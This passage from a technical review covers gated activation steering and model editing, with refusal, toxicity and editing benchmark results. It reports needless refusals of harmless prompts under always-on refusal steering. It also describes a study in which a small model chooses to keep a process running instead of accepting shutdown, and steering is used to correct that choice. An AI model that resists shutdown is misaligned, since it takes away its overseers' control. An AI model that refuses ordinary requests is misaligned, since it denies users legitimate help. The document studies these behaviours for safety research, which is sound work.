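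The system runs the test once, while the model first reads the prompt. If it detects the concept, it applies the behavior vector to every token of the reply. On Hermes 2 Pro, the test runs at layer 7 and the steering at layers 15 and 17 to 24, so the decision is ready before the first word of the answer. Testing once takes little compute, but the system does not test again if a harmless-looking prompt leads to a harmful reply.

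### Refusal rates with and without the gate

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, and 500 harmless prompts from Alpaca. The table shows refusal rates for five of the models.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, always-on | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, always-on | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
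| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100 | 90.7 | 0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Zephyr Beta 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

The gate removes nearly all the needless refusals that always-on steering causes. It brings Hermes 2 Pro close to Llama 2 13B, a model with extensive safety training that refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. But in six of the seven models, CAST refused between 7 and 16 percentage points fewer harmful prompts than always-on steering did. The gate does not cause every failure. Danube 3 refused only 77.1% of harmful prompts even with the vector always on, so no gate could have brought it near 100%.

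On Hermes 2 Pro, the refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 1.0% to 2.4%, a difference of seven prompts out of 500. That is a small sample for estimating a rate that matters so much in deployment. If the measured rates held and one request in a thousand were harmful, the gate would add 640 correct refusals and about 14,000 needless ones per million requests. Always-on steering would add about 907,000 needless ones.

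Lee and colleagues' method of counting refusals may also inflate the figures in the harmful column. They counted a reply as a refusal if a classifier labeled it one or if it contained any of a list of words and phrases, including "sorry", "violence", "harm" and "illegal". A model that complies with a request about violence is fairly likely to use that word, and its reply would then count as a refusal. This would raise the unsteered figures too, so it matters more for the absolute rates than for the comparison between designs.

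### Combining and reversing conditions

"Harmful" is a broad condition, and a company may want separate rules for separate topics. CAST can use an OR rule to refuse a prompt that meets any of several conditions, such as hate speech or legal opinion. Each condition can have its own layer and threshold. But if five conditions each fire wrongly on 1% of ordinary prompts, the combined rule could fire wrongly on as many as 5%.

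To test such rules, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite Alpaca prompts in five versions: sexual content, legal opinion, hate speech, crime planning and health consultation. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three aspects of copyright law" and "Write three actions for a heist". The versions share a sentence structure, so a gate can't distinguish them by form. They could add refusal for a chosen category, or remove it by subtracting the behavior vector. When they did both at once, the added refusals tended to be less reliable because the rules could conflict.

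Reversing the comparison makes the gate fire on every prompt that doesn't meet the condition. A health assistant could then refuse all prompts that aren't about health, and its developers wouldn't have to list the topics to avoid. The reversed gate also worked on four categories that the researchers had left out when building the vectors: gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware. This is not very surprising, because the rule refuses any prompt that doesn't resemble the permitted topic.

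How well a restriction works depends on the topic. Restricting a model to hate speech led it to refuse other categories more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions did. Lee and colleagues used a separate model that represents sentences as vectors to measure the average distance between each category's prompts and those of the other categories. The restriction worked better when the distance was greater. Legal questions are closer to other subjects, since people also ask about law when they write about health, money or crime. This is a problem for the company that wants to block legal advice but allow courtroom scenes, because a gate is least reliable where topics overlap.

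A gate also does not determine what the correction should do once triggered. *ALTSTEER* (2026) makes this point about CAST and several related methods, including AdaSteer, which adjusts steering strength using separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and SafeSwitch, which uses a probe to switch refusal on. *ALTSTEER* steers toward a refusal and then toward a constructive alternative in the same reply. A referral to a lawyer would presumably annoy a wrongly flagged novelist less than a flat refusal would, so this kind of correction could reduce the harm from false firings.

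### Scaling the correction with a probe

A hard gate applies the same steering to every prompt past its threshold and none to the rest, so two similar prompts near the threshold can be treated very differently. Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), which Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues published in December 2025, avoids this abrupt change by scaling the steering vector according to a probe's output.

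DSAS needs three small sets of sentences, each with 32 examples in the main experiments. The source set shows the unwanted behavior, such as toxic text, and the target set shows what should replace it. The control set contains text that steering should leave alone. The source and target sets determine the steering vector, while the probe learns to distinguish source from control. Keeping the control set separate from the target set matters when the target is narrow. If the target sentences are refusals, for example, a gate that protected only refusals would steer all other text.

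With 64 sentences and thousands of numbers per hidden state, a classifier can separate its training data perfectly by chance. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues therefore reduce the hidden states to five directions before training a logistic regression classifier at each layer. The steering at each layer depends on that layer's score for each token. If steering at one layer has already moved a token away from the toxic region, the next layer's classifier gives it a lower score and the correction weakens.

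One demonstration steered a model away from bananas. When asked to continue a story about a monkey that loves bananas, the model with gated steering wrote about cheese or other fruit, though one version drifted into text about numbers and files. It also continued an unrelated fairy tale about an old man in a forest. With always-on steering, even at half the strength, the model broke off from the fairy tale into computer code in two of three versions.

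To compare the methods fairly, the researchers varied the strength of each and reported the lowest toxicity it could reach while accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 3% and perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how poorly a model predicts the text) rose by at most 5%. The table gives the percentage of toxic replies.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
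| Difference-of-means vector, always on | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Same vector with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |

The soft gate lowered toxicity in all three models, and it did the same with two other ways of computing the steering. It works indirectly, by doing so little damage to ordinary text that developers can steer toxic text more strongly before they reach the limit on that damage.

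CAST, by contrast, did much worse than always-on steering on Gemma 2 2B. Its perplexity and MMLU accuracy were almost identical to the unsteered model's, so it had used little of the allowed degradation. It probably did worse because its gate missed much of the toxic text, and stronger steering doesn't help on inputs the gate misses.

In DSAS, a bad probe can instead make the correction always-on. If the probe can't distinguish source from control, its output stays near 0.5, and the system applies about half the chosen strength to everything, causing the side effects that the gate was meant to prevent. Developers can switch off steering at layers where the probe is inaccurate. The researchers did this for bananas at layers where accuracy was below 75%.

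Training can produce the same result. In another version, the researchers trained the gate and the steering together. At first the gate stayed near 1 for all text, because the training objective did not reward lower values. The researchers had to add a penalty for changing the hidden states of control sentences. With that penalty, one variant cut Gemma 2 2B's toxicity to 0.9%.

### Choosing which neurons to move

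CAST and DSAS decide whether and how strongly to steer, but they add the whole vector whenever they act. GAPS, which Fereidouni and colleagues published in September 2026, also decides which neurons to move. For neuron *i*, with current value *s*ᵢ, the update is

*s*ᵢ → *s*ᵢ + α × *g*(*s*) × *a*ᵢ × *b*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ) × *v*ᵢ

Here α is the strength, *g* is the gate for the whole token and *v*ᵢ is the neuron's entry in the steering vector. The other two factors are switches, each either 0 or 1. Setting some of the factors to 1 gives the simpler methods.

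| Method | *g* | *a*ᵢ | *b*ᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on steering | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CAST | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DSAS | anywhere from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GAPS | as in CAST or DSAS | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

The first switch, *a*ᵢ, stays fixed after setup and removes neurons that carry no reliable information about the concept. For each neuron, the researchers estimate the probability that a random toxic example gives a higher value than a random non-toxic one. A probability of one half means the neuron carries no information. They keep a neuron only if its probability differs from one half by more than seven times the standard deviation expected by chance. With 700 toxic and 700 non-toxic examples, they keep neurons with a probability below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

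The second switch, *b*ᵢ, depends on the neuron's current value. GAPS models each neuron's values on toxic and non-toxic text as two normal distributions and steers the neuron only if its value fits the toxic distribution better. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on non-toxic text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The switch then turns on when the value exceeds 1, the midpoint.

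This rule assumes that toxic and non-toxic text are equally common. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest that developers who expect mostly benign text could assume a lower share of toxic text. If they assumed 1%, the boundary in the example would move from 1 to about 3.3. Because the example relies on a single weak signal, this more cautious boundary would leave the switch off for most values typical of toxic text.

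The main test used 500 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, with ten continuations each. It set the same kind of limit on lost capability as the DSAS experiments. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations.

| Method | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52 | 6.42 |
| CAST | 3.70 | 3.56 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14 | 2.12 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48 | 2.32 |

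In the best case, the number of toxic continuations fell from 326 to 24 out of 5,000. Most of the improvement came from *b*ᵢ, the switch that detects whether a neuron is currently carrying the concept. With DSAS on Gemma-3, using only *b*ᵢ reduced toxicity to 1.26%, and using only *a*ᵢ, which identifies neurons that can carry the concept, reduced it to 2.06%.

The gains were smaller in a second task, removing mentions of seven concepts such as football and clouds. With CAST alone, Gemma-3 mentioned these concepts at 65% of its unsteered rate, and adding GAPS lowered this to 49%. For Qwen-3, adding GAPS lowered it only from 67% to 61%.

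The 0.48% figure is somewhat optimistic because Fereidouni and colleagues chose the cutoff of seven standard deviations on the same setting that produced it. Other cutoffs from five to nine gave between 0.40% and 0.70%, though, so the choice explains little of the gain. A more serious gap is that their budgeted comparison omits always-on steering. Their curves show both gates beating it on toxicity, as measured by perplexity. But when they used strong steering to remove concepts from Qwen-3, CAST reduced MMLU performance more than always-on steering did, and adding GAPS did not fully make up the difference.

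### Skipping text that already complies

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) asked whether conditional steering can reduce the damage steering does to written text. They steered models toward a topic, sentiment, reading level or degree of toxicity while the models summarized chat dialogues, news articles and scientific papers. Strong always-on steering made the summaries repetitive and led models to invent facts that suited the steering, such as happy events that weren't in the source.

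The gate tests whether the text already has the desired property, not whether it touches a forbidden subject. For each token, it locates the hidden state along the line through the average negative example, at 0, and the average positive example, at 1. If the state lies beyond 1, the system skips steering for that token.

In the two-dimensional flattery example, steering toward plain replies would put the flattering average (5, 4) at 0 and the plain average (2, 0) at 1. The pancake recipe at (4, −3) lies at 1.24, so the gate leaves it unsteered. The sincere letter of recommendation at (6, 1) lies at 0.36 and is steered at full strength, because the gate uses the same direction that makes praise look like flattery.

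On Gemma 4B, conditional steering reduced quality less than always-on steering did, but it also gave weaker control. For the reading level of scientific summaries, the steering effect was 0.41 lower and the quality loss 0.08 lower. The results varied widely, with a spread of 0.3 for the effect and 0.2 for the quality loss. For sentiment in chat summaries, however, the quality loss was 0.1 lower and the average effect did not change.

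This result differs from the GAPS results, even though *b*ᵢ also skips what already looks right, because the two experiments set steering strength differently. Braun and colleagues used the same strength with and without the gate, so skipping tokens was almost certain to weaken the correction. Fereidouni and colleagues let each method use the greatest strength that kept quality loss within its limit. A gate helps when developers use the quality it preserves to steer more strongly, which the summarization experiment did not allow.

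Braun and colleagues got their best balance of control and quality by combining moderate steering with an instruction in the prompt. They also found that larger models tolerate always-on steering better than smaller ones. If that holds more widely, the harm *d* from an always-on correction shrinks as models grow, and so does the advantage of a gate. The pattern doesn't hold for refusal in the CAST experiments, where always-on steering raised needless refusals from 3.0% to 80.6% on the largest model (32 billion parameters).

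### Using sparse-autoencoder features as gates

A single sparse autoencoder feature can both detect a concept and provide the direction for steering. The autoencoder computes how active the feature is in a hidden state, and this value is zero on most tokens. When the feature is active, the system steers along the direction the autoencoder associates with it. This method requires finding the right feature but not collecting contrasting examples.

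Tilde Research's *Sieve*, a December 2024 collaboration with the researcher Adam Karvonen, applies this kind of steering to a practical problem. The company Benchify was using language models to write fuzz tests, which try a program on many generated inputs to find bugs. It wanted tests without regular expressions, a compact notation for matching patterns in text, but the models kept using them. Marks reports in *Sam Marks's Shortform* that the company had already tried better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers. Trying to fix the problem in the prompt made the models neglect other instructions.

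Tilde Research compared constant steering with steering applied only to tokens, or only to inputs, where the feature is active. It also tested ordinary steering vectors and probes. It used Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and trained new autoencoders for Llama on a billion tokens of Python code and coding instructions. According to Tilde Research's *sieve coding*, the training took about nine hours on an A100 GPU. The autoencoder-based methods gave the best trade-offs between avoiding regular expressions and preserving performance.

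It is hard to tell how much of this success is due to the gate, because the autoencoder methods also steer in a different direction from the vectors and probes they beat. Marks was surprised that steering caused so few side effects, and suspected that someone skilled at generating training data could build a probe that does better. He thought there was about a 30% chance that the team had just been unlucky with its probe data. A commenter on his post proposed the simpler method of searching the output for regular expressions and generating the code again if any appear. A text search would be a nearly perfect gate for this task, but few concepts that developers want to suppress are so easy to find.

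Other evidence on sparse autoencoders is mixed. On the AxBench benchmark, they steered worse than a set of simple methods. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark was not entirely fair to autoencoders, but they call their paper only a partial rebuttal.

### Unfamiliar and near-miss inputs

All these experiments used open models, most with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most tested the gate on data similar to the data used to build it. In the CAST experiments, the harmful test prompts came from Sorry-Bench, and the prompts used to build the harm condition were machine-generated variations on it. Fereidouni and colleagues took their training and test prompts for toxicity from the same collection. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested their gate on a different collection from the one used to build it, so their toxicity results are better evidence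 that a gate can handle new material.

Most of the harmless inputs were easy to distinguish from the inputs meant to trigger steering. A typical pair in the CAST data consists of a request for misogynistic insults and a question about which continent Tunisia is in. MMLU and Wikipedia, which the DSAS and GAPS experiments used to measure side effects, contain few non-toxic passages that look toxic. The control sentences for the banana gate were harder to distinguish because they matched the banana sentences in structure. For example, a sentence giving the scientific name of the banana had a counterpart about the domestic cat. A sentence about plantains would have been a harder test, because plantains are more like bananas than cats are. The 500 Alpaca prompts are even easier than these controls, so the low refusal rates on them provide little evidence about how a gate handles harmless requests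 that resemble harmful ones.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) tests a gate on kinds of scenario absent from its training data. A very small model chooses between accepting a shutdown and keeping a process running. When a classifier detects a shutdown scenario and the model's answer is to keep the process running, the system tries up to five steering strengths. It uses the weakest one that changes the answer without shifting much probability to tokens that aren't valid answers. If none meets these conditions, the system keeps the original answer.

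On 96 new shutdown scenarios and 96 unrelated ones, the classifier detected 75% of the shutdown scenarios and wrongly flagged eight of the unrelated ones. Its precision was 90%, but it would be far lower if shutdown scenarios were rare.

None of the eight false firings changed the model's answer, which is weak evidence that checking the result of a correction can make up for an unreliable gate. The steering changed the answer in only two of the 96 shutdown scenarios, and in each of those only when Davaripour presented the options in one of the two orders, so it would seldom change an unrelated answer even without the check.

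## Editing facts in a model

Model editing is meant to change one fact, such as who runs a company, and nothing else. Such a fact is relevant to only a few questions, whereas refusal and flattery turn up in all sorts of text. Developers can write the new fact into the model's weights, which process every input, or store it outside the original weights and use it only when a gate classifies a question as being about that fact.

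Researchers often test both designs with false facts, which a model can't have learned in training. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes an edit that makes a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. After such an edit, the model should answer "Paris" however a user words the question, but it should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.

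### Writing the fact into the weights

Meng and colleagues first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact. They added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Then they restored the original hidden states one at a time. Restoring the state at the last token of the name, at layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward part of the layers, which processes each token separately.

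Their editing method, ROME, treats one matrix *W* in the feed-forward part as an associative memory. The matrix receives a key *k*, a vector that represents the subject, and returns a value *v*, a vector that carries what the model recalls about the subject, so *Wk* = *v*. ROME edits a fact in three steps:

1. Record the Space Needle's key after each of 50 short random texts and average the results to get *k*₁.
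2. Search for a value *v*₁ that makes the model complete a sentence about the Space Needle's location with "Paris", while changing as little as possible about what the model takes the Space Needle to be.
3. Change *W* so that it returns *v*₁ for *k*₁.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give the simplest version of the third step, which adds this matrix to *W*:

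Δ = (*v*₁ − *Wk*₁)*k*₁ᵀ / (*k*₁ᵀ*k*₁)

For any other key *k*, the output then changes by

Δ*k* = (*v*₁ − *Wk*₁) × (*k*₁·*k*) / (*k*₁·*k*₁)

This makes a weight edit self-limiting. The edited matrix processes every token, but the edit changes its output only to the extent that the token's key overlaps with the Space Needle's. Suppose keys had two numbers and the Space Needle's was (3, 4). A word in a pancake recipe with the key (4, −3) has no overlap, so its value stays the same. If the Seattle Aquarium's key were (5, 0), its value would receive 15/25, or 60%, of the change, and the model's output might place the aquarium in Paris too. The full ROME formula reduces this spillover by using statistics from Wikipedia text to favor directions that few other keys share.

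Finding the right layer may matter less than it seems. Singh (2026) notes in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* that later research found edits often work equally well in layers that the noise experiments do not highlight.

#### From one fact to thousands

ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, from 2023, edits thousands by spreading the changes over several layers. MEMIT computes an update that gives the right values for the new facts while disturbing a sample of existing facts as little as possible. These two aims conflict, so each batch of edits can damage old knowledge a little.

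Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced this compromise with a constraint. Let the columns of *K*₀ be the keys of facts that the edit should preserve. AlphaEdit multiplies the update by a matrix *P* that removes every direction these keys use, which is the same null-space construction that AlphaSteer applies to hidden states. The result is

(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀

so the edited matrix returns exactly the old values for the preserved facts. The complete updates show how little separates the two methods:

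MEMIT: *RK*₁ᵀ(*K*ₚ*K*ₚᵀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ + *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ)⁻¹

AlphaEdit: *RK*₁ᵀ*P*(*K*ₚ*K*ₚᵀ*P* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ*P* + *I*)⁻¹

Here *K*₁ holds the keys of the new facts, *K*ₚ holds those of earlier edits, *I* is the identity matrix, and *R* is the difference between the values required for the new facts and those *W* currently returns. The term *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ makes MEMIT's update smaller in the directions of the preserved facts' keys, whereas *P* removes those directions from the update.

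The guarantee depends on how well *K*₀ represents what the model knows. Nobody can list everything a model knows, so the method estimates *K*₀ from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. Like AlphaSteer, it also treats small eigenvalues as zero. The table shows the results of 2,000 edits that Fang and colleagues made to Llama 3 8B using CounterFact, a set of false facts. The first two columns give the percentage of cases in which the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

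| Method | Edited question | Paraphrase | Neighboring facts intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit is clearly the best of the three, but it still lowered the model's score on neighboring facts, which concern similar subjects, by more than 21 points. The keys for these facts probably overlap most with those of the edited facts.

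Suresh and Hariharan reproduced these results and then kept editing. After 5,000 edits, AlphaEdit's success on CounterFact was between 48% and 49% on all four models they tested, which is close to chance. GPT-J, an older open model, was back at 98% after 10,000 edits, but they could not say whether this recovery was real. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. Its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones on XSTest also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits, although none of the edits concerned safety.

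AlphaEdit also barely worked on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Gemma 2 rescales the output of the edited part of the layer, which may break the method's assumption that the edit passes through unchanged.

Not all weight editors collapse this way. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied two recent ones, UltraEdit and RLEdit, that remained effective through 20,000 edits. Both normalize the gradients behind each update, using averages that they refresh as edits arrive. Performance collapsed without this normalization. Early edits also made later ones more successful, because the averages became more accurate. However, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, found that UltraEdit became worse at leaving other knowledge unchanged as edits accumulated, with its locality on Llama 3.1 8B falling from 0.53 after 2,000 edits to 0.42 after 10,000.

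### Damage that the usual tests miss

Researchers usually check whether the edited fact changed, whether paraphrases changed with it and whether unrelated answers stayed the same. A model can pass all three checks and still have lost an important ability. Many deployed systems add retrieved documents to the prompt, so the model's answer can come from either its weights or those documents. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested how editing affects which source the model relies on for unedited facts.

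For each fact, Anand wrote one passage that agreed with the model's memory and three that contradicted it. The contradictions took the form of a genuine update, a plain false claim and a false claim with a show of authority. Anand then measured how strongly the model preferred one answer to the other:

*M* = log P(alternative answer) − log P(remembered answer)

If a model weighs evidence well, it should be right more often when the margin *M* is far from zero. A system could then answer when the margin is large and abstain when it is small.

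Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B with a gently tuned version of LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. The model's MMLU score stayed at 0.6275, but its margins became a much less reliable indicator of whether it was right. The error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2% among the quarter of decisions with the largest margins.

Anand summarizes the loss with the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is roughly the average error rate as a system goes from answering only its most confident questions to answering all of them. The area rose by 0.107 after the LoRA edits and by 0.102 after 1,000 MEMIT edits, but by only 0.005 after random weight changes of similar size. Even random damage severe enough to cut the MMLU score to 0.3725 raised the area by only 0.088, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the effect. LoRA also made the model more likely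 to stick to its memory, while MEMIT made it more likely to accept what it was told.

The damage also appeared in a test with real document search, where accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% with LoRA and 45.4% with MEMIT. This was a stress test, since the search returned a correct document, an outdated one and an adversarial one for every question. On a second model, Mistral 7B, the size of the effect varied more than threefold depending on the order of the same 1,000 edits. The LoRA edits also nearly tripled the model's perplexity, so tracking perplexity as well as MMLU would have given a developer some warning.

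Three of the five pairs of model and method that Anand tried did far worse. AlphaEdit on Qwen, and MEMIT and an aggressively tuned LoRA on Mistral, scored between 0.21 and 0.28 on MMLU after 1,000 edits, where guessing gives 0.25. Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout and locality looked normal, so testing only the edits and their neighbors would not have shown that the models could no longer answer general questions. Anand estimated the knowledge to be preserved from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have made AlphaEdit and MEMIT more destructive than necessary.

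### Storing the fact outside the weights

An editor that stores edits outside the original weights can't damage those weights, and developers can undo an edit by deleting its entry. The difficulty is matching questions to edits.

The model editor SERAC (Mitchell et al., 2022) keeps a list of edits such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". A scope classifier compares each new question with every edit on the list. If an edit applies, a second model, called the counterfactual model, answers the question using the best-matching edit. It can therefore handle "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", which has a different answer from the stored edit.

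Mitchell and colleagues trained the two parts separately. The classifier learned from edits paired with questions, some of which were in scope, while the counterfactual model learned to answer the in-scope ones. Neither part needs access to the original model's weights, so one editor can serve several models. Edits can also describe behavior. With the entry "Topic: vaccines. Sentiment: positive", a small chatbot that had called vaccines bad began to praise them. But the counterfactual model writes every in-scope answer, so its ability limits the quality of those answers.

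GRACE, from *Aging with GRACE* (2022), puts the gate inside the model. For each edit, it stores a hidden state as the key, a replacement value and a radius. If a later hidden state lies within the radius of a key, GRACE uses the stored value as the layer's output. Otherwise the model runs as before. What happens to a new edit depends on where its hidden state lies:

- If it is far from every stored key, GRACE adds a new entry.
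- If it is near a key with the same answer, GRACE enlarges that key's radius.
- If it is near a key with a different answer, GRACE splits the region between them.

GRACE's weak point is its radius. Fang, Xie and Ran tested GRACE on four models. It left unrelated answers intact on all four and recalled at least 99% of edits on three, but it gave the new answer to only 1% to 6% of paraphrases. The hidden state of a reworded question usually falls outside the radius, so GRACE doesn't apply the edit.

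WISE, from 2024, combines the two designs. It keeps the original weights as a main memory, trains a side memory to hold the edits and uses a router to choose between them. It trains different groups of edits into different parts of the side memory, then merges the parts. WISE handles paraphrases much better than GRACE, but edits that share weights can interfere with one another. After 100 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, WISE recalled 90% of them. This fell to 63% after 1,000 edits and 21% after 10,000.

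#### Matching by direction

HoReN, which Fang, Xie and Ran published in May 2026, keeps GRACE's list of keys and values but matches queries to keys differently. It scales every key and query to length 1, so only their directions affect the match. Fang, Xie and Ran argue that the length of these vectors mostly reflects wording, while the direction identifies the fact. On Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 edits, this change alone raised success on paraphrases from 7% to 33%.

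HoReN then moves the query slightly toward the stored keys that it most resembles:

*q* → (1 − γ)*q* + γ*q*′, rescaled to length 1

Here γ is 0.1, and *q*′ is an average of the stored keys, weighted toward the most similar ones and also scaled to length 1. If the cosine similarity between the result and the nearest key exceeds a threshold, HoReN adds that key's value to the layer's output. This step raised success on paraphrases from 33% to 93%, while locality stayed at 99%.

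For example, suppose the threshold is 0.80 and a paraphrase has a similarity of 0.78 to the right key. If *q*′ is almost equal to that key, the step raises the similarity to about 0.82 and the gate fires. An unrelated question at 0.30 would reach 0.40 at most. Repeating the step many times would pull every question toward some stored edit, so HoReN takes only one step.

In this example, the step has the same effect as lowering the threshold to about 0.76. Fang, Xie and Ran kept the threshold fixed when they compared versions, so the comparison doesn't show how much a lower threshold would have achieved without the step.

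HoReN scaled far better than the other editors tested. After 50,000 edits, its scores for edits, paraphrases and locality were all above 0.89. The stored entries would then take up about 200 million parameters, since each thousand edits adds about four million. HoReN's locality was much lower, between 0.63 and 0.68, on a dataset whose control questions share subjects and relations with the edits. AlphaEdit scored 0.17 to 0.27 on these questions.

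*MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) stores each edit in certain columns of an extra matrix, chosen by which of a layer's activations are largest for the edit's prompt. For a new prompt, the method finds the closest edit and switches on its columns only if the two prompts' sets of largest activations overlap enough. The paper tests the method with up to 15,000 edits.

### Testing edits as users would

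Many published scores come from tests that help the model. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) identifies the two practices that inflate results most. One is teacher forcing, where the test feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks only whether it would have predicted each token. The other is cutting off the reply at the length of the correct answer, which hides whatever the model would have said next.

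A more realistic test used questions that models had answered wrongly. An edited model received ordinary instructions, wrote its own answer and stopped on its own, and another model judged the result. Six methods averaged 38.5% success on Llama 2 7B, whereas standard tests usually give about 96%. The table shows five of the methods, with all figures in percentages. FT-M is a form of ordinary fine-tuning.

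| Method | One edit, standard test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated answers intact after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100 | 61.1 | 53.1 | 7.2 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 | 19.5 | 18.4 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 100 |

Some edited models kept generating text after giving the correct answer. One repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. Another correctly gave April 1st as the date of April Fools' Day, then added that it ends at noon on April 2nd.

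GRACE failed mainly for a different reason. On Llama 3 8B, putting an instruction before the edited question cut its score from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with teacher forcing. Without teacher forcing, the score fell to 3.6%. The instruction probably moves the hidden state out of the radius, even though the question is unchanged. Singh also measured a success rate of zero for GRACE on CounterFact with three models.

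GRACE's perfect locality is unimpressive because its gate almost never fires. This leaves the model practically unedited, and an unedited model would also score 100%.

For a single edit, ROME and MEMIT did much better than the two methods with gates. After 1,000 edits, ROME and MEMIT were useless, while FT-M kept more than half of its edits but ruined almost everything else. MEMIT was at a disadvantage because Yang and colleagues applied the edits one at a time, but even with all 1,000 edits in a single batch, its success rate on Llama 3 8B was below 30%. HoReN came too late to be included in this comparison. In HoReN's own tests, GRACE had nearly perfect recall on most models, so those tests are probably easier, and HoReN's scores might also fall under realistic conditions.

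A weight edit is always active, so it doesn't depend on a mechanism to detect when it applies, but earlier text in the conversation can still bring back the old fact. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model edited to believe that Tim Cook works for Amazon. After a question about who develops the iPhone, the model again said that he works for Apple. Edits made with MEMIT, a weight-editing method, succeeded about 91% of the time with no preceding text and 69% when a sentence closely related to the old answer came first.

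### Questions that no edit should answer

A gate should find the right edit and not fire when there is none. Singh showed that common benchmarks can't measure whether a gate correctly stays off. The experiment used INLAY, an editor that stores each edit as a row containing a summary of the question and the tokens of the answer. When its gate fires, INLAY raises the scores of those tokens so that the model produces them.

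For each of 1,689 queries from three datasets, Singh tried every action the system could take: reciting the stored answer, reasoning over the retrieved text, or ignoring the edits. A perfect router, which picks the best action for each query with hindsight, got 78.74% right. A fixed rule that recites the answer where it can and otherwise reasons over the text did equally well, because ignoring the edits was never the only action that worked.

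Every question is designed to require the edited answer, so a model that relies on its old knowledge gets it wrong. The share of inputs in scope, *p* in the cost formula, is 1, and false firings add nothing to the cost because there are no out-of-scope inputs to trigger them.

Singh then removed the relevant edit for a random half of the queries, so the system should ignore the remaining edits when answering them. A perfect router now beat the fixed rule by 4.2 percentage points, and on 52 queries only ignoring the edits worked. Deleting edits is an artificial way to create queries with no relevant edit, and the gain depends on how many there are. A good router should help much more in ordinary use, where most questions have nothing to do with any edit.

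Singh extends this criticism to all editors with scope classifiers. That goes a little far, since editing researchers usually do measure locality on separate questions. Mitchell and colleagues included some hard ones, such as a question about one ship after an edit about another. But many locality questions are easy, such as their question about which continent a mountain is on after an edit about a software license.

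Better tests would also help developers design gates. When Singh raised the required confidence of INLAY's gate from 0.85 to 0.97, no decisions changed, because the wrong matches already scored above 0.97. Requiring the best match to beat the runner-up by 0.15 worked better, raising locality from 57% to 100% in a test with 400 edits on GPT-2 XL.

### Consequences that should follow

Suppose a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris. Visitors should now pay for their tickets in euros, but the tower's height should stay the same. The question about tickets is therefore within the edit's scope and the one about height is not, although both name the Space Needle. A gate that applies the edit only to questions about location will miss the one about tickets, and the original model will answer in dollars. If the gate instead applies the edit whenever the Space Needle comes up, it will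 also do so for the question about height.

Even when a gate fires correctly, the answer may still be wrong. INLAY can only output "Paris", which is the wrong answer to a question about currency. SERAC's counterfactual model could in principle infer the right answer, since it receives the edit along with the question.

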